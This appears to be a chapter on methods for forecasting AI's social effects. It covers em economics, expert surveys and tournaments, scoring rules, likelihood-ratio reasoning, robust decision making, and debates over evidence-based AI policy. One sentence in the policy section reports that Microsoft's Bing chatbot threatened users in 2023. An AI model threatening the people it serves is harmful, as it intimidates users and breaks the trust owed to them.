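Hanson's main argument is about wages. If running a copy of a skilled accountant costs £2 an hour while accountants earn £30, anyone who can make copies will profit by running more of them, which pushes the wage down towards £2. Hanson concludes that most ems (emulated human brains) would earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware, even as the economy doubled every month or so. Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned property or shares could become rich.

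This prediction relies on competition between sellers, which economists have observed in many markets. It would fail if governments limited copying or if the ems organised to keep wages up, and Hanson deliberately assumed little regulation. Other parts of the book rest on weaker regularities. For example, he expects ems to hold values closer to those of farming societies than of rich modern ones, because they would be poor and work hard. In human history, poverty came with large families, infectious disease and village life, and ems would have none of these. Nobody knows which of these conditions shaped farmers' values, so we can't tell whether the correlation between poverty and those values would hold for ems.

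Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 5% overall. AI companies have since built language models rather than scanned brains, which removes his reason for applying psychology and sociology. His wage argument is less affected because it requires only a worker that is cheap to copy, whether or not it has a human mind.

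### Experiments in simulated futures

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose putting present-day people into a simulation of an imagined future instead of reasoning about how people would behave in one. Experimenters describe or simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and record what the participants choose or do.

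The simulation can be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or an actor. In "Wizard of Oz" experiments, a hidden person plays a machine more capable than any available, such as a robot boss whose orders participants can obey or refuse. The three researchers helped to run the best-known simulation study, the Moral Machine, which collected over 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Related surveys found that people wanted such cars to save as many lives as possible but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. A regulator could learn about that conflict before the cars went on sale.

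Other experimenters had people play cooperation games with software agents years before such agents were common. Participants cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with a person, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine. As more people deal with AI agents, researchers can check whether people treat them the same way outside the laboratory, a test that few other methods for studying future societies offer.

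Rahwan and colleagues describe three ways that experiments that simulate future technologies can go wrong. Participants may be bad at imagining how they would react. The real technology may differ from the simulated one, as happened when surveys about nanotechnology asked people how they felt about using it to enhance their minds. And society may have changed by the time the technology arrives, as when people became more willing to accept care robots during the COVID-19 pandemic. Better simulations help with the first problem but not the other two.

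Rahwan and colleagues advise experimenters to choose technologies that exist at least as a small prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. They find it hard to design experiments around AI's "civilization-changing scenarios" and recommend studying narrower uses, such as self-driving cars or medical triage. An afternoon's experiment could show whether people accept a machine's decision on a claim for unemployment benefit, but not what happens to politics after machines have decided every claim for thirty years and most voters depend on the benefit.

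## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers cannot run an experiment on thirty years of machine decisions, but they can ask experts what they expect. A survey collects the experts' answers once. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities, revise them as news and arguments come in, and receive a score once the outcome is known. Researchers can use these scores to judge how much to trust the same people's forecasts about a transformed society, if skill at one kind of question carries over to the other.

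### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a forecaster who puts a 90% chance on an event. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (The intelligence tournament that tested scenario training added the errors on "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.)

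Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but says 90% to sound decisive has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while saying 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

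Answers to questions about dates need more processing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses a regular survey of AI researchers in which each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. For example, many curves fit the same three points, and they can differ widely for later years.

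### Sixty-nine years between two questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the October 2023 survey round, which 2,778 published AI researchers answered. Their combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast for all occupations becoming fully automatable did not reach 50% until 2116.

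An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for occupations by saying that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, which is also a question about capability. People may think of writing a program when asked about "every task" and of a nurse or a judge when asked about "every occupation". Sarma and colleagues report that a change of framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

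The two dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the 2022 round. These shifts are better evidence than either date alone because the questions were similar in both years, though the 2023 round drew on six conferences instead of two.

One prediction from a later round already looks decades too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems.

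### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had top records in scored tournaments, mostly on short-range political questions. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other participants' accuracy. Prizes can't be paid after human extinction, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

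The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but the organisers concluded that few had changed their minds.

The tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

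| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected less than AI achieved, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of these probabilities would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the true ratio is much smaller.

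Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on two climate questions. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. AI and climate experts both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. They may simply have been optimistic about their own fields rather than more insightful.

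Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat extending the current trend.

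Accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction risk, so it didn't show whose long-range views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The AI experts' better results on benchmark questions are a reason to prefer their forecasts of benchmarks, but they give little reason to prefer the 3% estimate of extinction risk to the 0.38% one.

### The panel of 2026

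The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its spring 2026 survey asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

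Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive give earlier dates than forecasts that allow for it never arriving. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it comes at all, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so on these figures AGI becomes as likely as not in the late 2050s. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, about 30 years earlier, though this is a narrower milestone.

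On shorter-term questions, the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts' median forecast was 2030. Both groups thought the best AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

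The panel also rated AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or higher, yet their median answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but at least some experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it can do nearly all office work.

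The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a later survey, from May and June, that asked about catastrophes under different speeds of progress. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, experts also see a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. These are the kind of conditional estimates Sarma and colleagues recommend, but they don't show how much a particular policy would lower the risk.

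Question wording caused trouble here too. The panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

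In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute first reported a survey result of 23% as the probability of rapid progress. It had actually asked what share of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the description after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. Someone who was sure that progress would be borderline, and that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, could have answered 25% without giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

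### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared recent forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

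He includes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. If OpenAI's solution counts, his Brier score for that forecast is (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86.

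*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by the later date of 2040. Scored the same way, that forecast gets a respectable 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how early the solution came. To measure timing, forecasters need to be asked about several deadlines.

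Todd's ranking is good evidence of who was right in this period, but weaker evidence of forecasting skill. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one. Because the faster trend continued, anyone who habitually predicts fast progress did well on every question that depended on that trend. If progress had slowed, the company leaders might have ranked low in the same comparison.

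A separate survey of 421 people interested in AI, taken around the start of 2025, came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on three other tests, but too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They did no better than those who expected such machines later, so the results don't favour the earlier date.

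### From capability to social change

The 421 forecasters did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Because the first forecast was too low and the second too high, assuming that everything would happen faster would not have corrected both.

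Todd reports that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on output and employment so far. This is weak evidence that they can predict AI's effects on society, since anyone who assumed no change would have done just as well. The harder test will come when employment starts to change. People who agree about AI's future capabilities may still forecast employment badly, as the economists' disagreement about labour-force participation suggests.

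Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about 2026 were mostly right, while most of the political and cultural ones were wrong. For example, the scenario predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks and that AI would change people's political views. Kokotajlo says he was probably wrong about political views. Nardo sees a similar pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would centralise its AI development by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

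Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can often predict capabilities by extending a steady trend, but have no such trend for how voters will react to job losses or whether governments will negotiate. This is plausible, but it rests on two scenarios by overlapping groups of writers, and Kokotajlo did predict one policy response, controls on chip exports. The 2022 tournament also suggests that skill at one kind of forecast doesn't carry over to the other. Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on political questions, and that skill didn't help them predict AI benchmarks. Researchers could test the idea by scoring the same people's forecasts of benchmarks and of social measures such as unemployment or new laws, then checking whether people who are accurate on one are accurate on the other. They would need questions on which the social measures change.

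### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Philip Tetlock and colleagues collected some of the few scored forecasts that reach decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people to estimate the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various borders would change or regions would break away. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

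He chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a fair chance. They would have been certain to fail if asked to name the American president 25 years ahead, and a question about whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb would have been too easy. He needed outcomes that were uncommon but not extremely rare, with change in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years.

| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others |
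| --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than other forecasters. They also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though it used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, both groups beat the average-rate rule, but specialists had no advantage, and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast as it did on proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead.

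So long-range political forecasting isn't always hopeless, but the evidence is thin. Only four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the lists (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues say they favored the forecasters by asking easy questions about a calm period.

The result also has limited relevance to AI because it concerns slow variables. A specialist could do well by knowing which countries had weapons programmes and assuming that the world would otherwise work much as before. People who expect transformative AI doubt that assumption.

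The study also shows that luck can affect scores on rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. With the same knowledge and reasoning, they would have scored worse than the others if one had. The two groups' estimates for the period to 2097 were almost identical, at 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change a reader's view of the risk over that century.

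### Why rare events hardly affect a record

Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use either person's record on other questions to decide whom to believe, even setting aside the lack of a reference class.

They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

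The second forecaster errs only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%. Each error worsens the logarithmic score by about 0.01, so the average penalty over all events is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 to each forecast's score, so its typical effect on the average of N forecasts is √(0.1 / N). With a hundred million forecasts that is 0.00003, small enough for a gap of 0.0001 to be detectable. Under the Brier score the gap is only about 0.000001, so detecting it takes many more forecasts.

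These numbers depend on how the test is set up. In the thought experiment, the two forecasters answer different questions, so one can be luckier than the other. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Roughly five of those 1,000 events would happen, while a forecaster who said 1% every time would have predicted ten.

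Researchers can therefore detect overestimates of rare events by asking enough questions about such events. But an ordinary record, built mostly on elections and benchmarks, gives almost no support to anyone's figure for extinction, and it can't show that a 3% estimate is too high either. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are inflated, partly because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily that an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of the range. This is only partly right, because someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be correct gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure but is also the probability that follows from those beliefs.

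The choice of score still matters for disasters. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, almost the same as the 1.00 for one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 13.8. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score when missing a cataclysm would be much worse than a false alarm.

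Narayanan and Kapoor still support forecasting milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, because these forecasts come due often enough to judge forecasters by their record. In 2024 they also advised readers who gave the extinction estimates any weight to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Benchmark results published since then weaken that advice for the part of the estimates that depends on how fast AI will improve.

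AI systems may make it possible to build longer forecasting records on rare events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far their skill falls on other kinds. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the best AI team, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the gap far too small to be statistically significant. An AI could easily estimate the chance of a coup in 195 countries every month, a task that would tire a human panel, and would have 2,340 scored forecasts after a year. Those forecasts would test how well it estimates small probabilities of coups, but they would be much weaker evidence of how well it estimates the probability of extinction, which would still have no scored cases.

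## Combining the evidence and deciding under uncertainty

Anyone estimating how AI will change society has to combine several weak pieces of evidence, because no precedent, growth record or panel of forecasters settles the question. If the pieces are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two facts that each double the odds of a hypothesis together quadruple them. But evidence about a transformed society comes from other times and places, and much of it repeats the same few ideas. Multiplying the ratios without allowing for these problems makes people far too confident.

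### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Take again the question of whether most people will still have paid work ten years after AI becomes able to do most office jobs. Suppose someone starts at even odds and has three reasons to answer yes. Factories took decades to switch to electric motors. The median economist in a 2026 survey expected only a moderate fall in the share of adults working or looking for work. And studies of programmers found that much of the extra code they produce with AI doesn't turn into finished software. The ratios in this table are invented:

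| Evidence | Ratio at face value | Ratio after shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory electrification | 4 | 2 |
| Economists' forecasts | 4 | 2 |
| Studies of programmers | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 36 | 6 |
| Resulting probability of "yes" | 97% | 86% |

The last column moves each ratio towards 1, because the evidence may not carry over to AI. Suppose that if factories are a good guide to offices, their slow change has a probability of 0.8 when the answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. If they are a poor guide, it is equally probable either way, say 0.5. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that factories are a good guide gets:

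(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.9

Raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 is quicker and gives nearly the same result. The table uses a power of ½, which turns 4 into 2 and ¼ into ½, so it weakens evidence on either side in the same way.

The 86% still counts one idea twice. Economists in the survey cited electrification in their written reasons, so the first two rows share the assumption that AI will spread like earlier machines. If that assumption is false, they fail together. The ratio we need for the forecasts is the one that applies once we already know about the factories. An economist who reasons from electric motors will probably forecast slow change whether or not it is coming. If such forecasts have a probability of 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.75 when it is no, their ratio is 1.2 instead of 2:

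2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 3.6

This gives a probability of 78%. If the economists had only repeated the lesson of the factories, their ratio would be 1 and the probability would be 75%.

Real evidence is also usually mixed. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed might have a likelihood ratio of ¼, which weakens to ½ because faster research is only indirect evidence about job losses. The odds then fall to 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%.

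Overlapping evidence is harder to spot in published research. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates for AGI as a strong signal because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. That warning is a good reason to give the shift less weight, since traders in prediction markets can read the surveys and survey respondents can read the models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that once a forecasting tournament has published its median, later forecasters may start from it. Their estimates could then converge without any new evidence.

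One way to check whether two pieces of evidence overlap is to look for a single discovery that would undermine both. For example, if hospitals and insurers began to reorganise around AI within a year or two, both the factory precedent and the economists' forecasts would become much weaker evidence.

### Averaging several models

Multiplying likelihood ratios suits separate facts that bear on one hypothesis, but not several models that each give a complete answer, because the people who build them usually draw on the same facts. Suppose two analysts start at even odds and each arrives at 80%. If they used different evidence, each found a likelihood ratio of 4, and the combined ratio of 16 gives a probability of 94%. Averaging their answers couldn't produce that, because an average is never more extreme than the most extreme answer in it. If they read the same reports, the probability stays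 at 80%, which is also their average.

Averaging requires weights, as it did with reference classes. One standard method starts with a weight for each model and updates it as results come in:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what happened

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 21.4% probability to the score that AI later achieved on a mathematics test, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. Someone who had trusted the groups equally would now weight them about 70 to 30. The new weights raise the average of their extinction risk estimates, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, from 1.7% to 2.2%. But forecasting a mathematics score more accurately is little guide to how well the experts judge extinction risk, so it would be safer to use the new weights only for forecasts of what AI can do.

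Averaging also assumes that one of the models is right. Suppose that firms take five years to reorganise around AI in one model and forty in another. Giving each model half the weight treats it as equally likely that all firms change quickly or that all change slowly. But software companies may take five years and hospitals forty. Some workers would then be certain to need help soon, and a government would prepare differently for that than for an even chance of a general crisis.

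### Choosing a policy without weighting the futures

Uncertainty is called deep when people can't agree on which model or probabilities to use. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, suggest then asking how we can choose actions today that fit our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. In their approach, robust decision making, analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions and look for the futures in which it fails. They then change the policy to deal with those futures and test it again.

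To compare policies, analysts often use regret, the amount by which a policy does worse in a given future than the best available alternative. Suppose a government can build a large support programme for office workers now, or wait until job losses appear. The table gives invented costs to society in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | AI stalls | Gradual change | Rapid change | Worst regret |
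| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 5 (4) | 12 (2) | 30 (0) | 4 |
| Wait | 1 (0) | 10 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |

Waiting is better in two of the three futures, but it costs £30 billion more than building now if change is rapid. A government that wants to keep its worst regret small should build now.

The table also shows that building now costs less on average if the chance of rapid change is above about 12%, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. Below about 6%, waiting costs less. Ministers therefore don't need to agree on whether the chance is 20% or 60% to make this decision.

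Analysts would then look for a better option. Suppose a small programme that expands automatically when job losses appear would cost £2 billion, £11 billion and £33 billion in the three futures. Its regrets would be £1 billion, £1 billion and £3 billion, so its worst regret would be lower than that of either original policy. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend building such mechanisms into policies. Their example from climate policy is a safety valve, which lets emissions cuts go ahead but stops them from becoming too expensive.

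The result depends on which futures are in the table. If the government leaves out rapid change, waiting has no regret. Somebody might instead add a future in which the programme backfires by encouraging firms to dismiss people, so that building costs £90 billion and waiting costs £20 billion. The worst regret from building then rises to £70 billion, and waiting looks better. An official who wants to exclude that future will probably say it is too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement of probability.

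Counting the futures in which a policy does well has a similar problem, because it treats every future someone chose to list as equally likely. Waiting comes out ahead in two of three futures, but if we split rapid change into one future where companies own the AI and another where the state does, it comes out ahead in only two of four.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, question robust satisficing, the rule of choosing a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. They ask whether the rule seems sensible only because its users implicitly rely on probabilities. They also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable policy when they could look for the best one and count robustness among its merits. They don't dismiss the rule, and they use arguments from decision theory and voting theory to choose between versions of it.

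Their first challenge seems right against anyone who says the method needs no probabilities, but the probabilities it needs can be much rougher. Deciding that rapid change is likely enough to include is easier than deciding whether its probability is 20% or 60%, and a published list of futures at least lets critics see what the government left out.

### Forecasts as scenarios, and triggers for thinking again

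For AI, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". A forecast that AGI might arrive by 2030 is then a reason to have a plan for 2030, even if most planners expect it later.

Sarma and colleagues consider the common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Early preparation may leave a country with useful experts and testing facilities even if AGI comes late. But regulation also does harm that is hard to see, such as discouraging research that would otherwise have begun, and someone could use the argument to justify almost any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate measures that are worth having on any timeline, such as the ability to test AI systems, from those that make sense only on some timelines.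 Postponing help for displaced workers, for example, assumes that change will be slow, and a government that does this should state that assumption.

Governments also need to know when to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues match the trigger to the policy:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale.
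- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages, but governments have to set up the payment systems years in advance.

One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Its weakness is that outsiders can't easily observe it. AI companies are best placed to measure automation, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the results because of competition and possible regulation.

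They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A trigger that only starts a review avoids part of this problem, but officials can postpone the review or ignore its result. It would help to name in advance who must carry out the review, by what date, and who will publish the reasons if nothing changes.

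Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. They therefore advise starting immediately and prioritizing actions that take little time.

### How much evidence a government needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the conflict between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect evidence about its effects on society. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The first edition, published in January 2025, warned that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI's abilities suddenly leapt ahead.

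More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks from future systems they had to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Although the report is meant to summarise the science, it also uses forecasts and four imagined scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress.

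In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. That month, in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets a high standard. They feared that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators didn't clearly understand the risks.

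Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence can stop people from collecting it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was too uncertain. The available evidence is also skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong.

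A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. The probability of nine safe flights is 91% if the chance of disaster is 1% per flight, and 39% if it is 10%. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.4, so engineers who took the nine flights as proof of safety were relying on weak evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to require labels sooner. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Without such rules, companies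 may avoid writing down the dangers they find, because lawyers could use the documents against them in court.

The cost table supports this argument. If the government gives rapid change a 10% chance and divides the rest equally between the other two futures, building now costs £10.65 billion on average, slightly less than waiting. If it could learn in advance which future was coming, it would choose the better policy each time, and the average cost would fall to £7.95 billion. Perfect early evidence would therefore be worth £2.7 billion. Reporting rules produce evidence that is far from perfect, but they could still be worth having if they cost a small fraction of that amount.

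Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the cost of registration practically negligible, since paperwork burdens small developers more than large ones. The threshold they defend, based on computing power or cost, partly addresses this problem because it would exempt most small developers.

They also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that it didn't list. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without giving details. The article should have listed those ties, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

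Companies might distort the evidence by flooding regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Their method counts what commenters cite, so it can't detect what a company knows and leaves out, which is a large part of what worries Casper and colleagues.

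### Beyond observed harm

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), accepts a much wider range of evidence than observed harm, including comparisons with historical cases, modelling, simulations and attempts to make AI systems misbehave. As the experts point out, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

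That example is easier than most questions about AI and society. Physicists could predict the damage from a bomb because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and explosions, but no comparably good theory predicts how voters will respond to mass unemployment. A simulation of an economy can show what follows from its assumptions, but the assumptions still need evidence. Bommasani and colleagues make a stronger argument from their historical cases, which they use mainly to support openness. Because tobacco companies suppressed research and energy companies documented climate risks internally, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that outsiders be able to check what AI companies say about safety. That lesson applies as long as AI companies also know things about their products that others don't, even if their motives are different. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting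 that the motives are the same.

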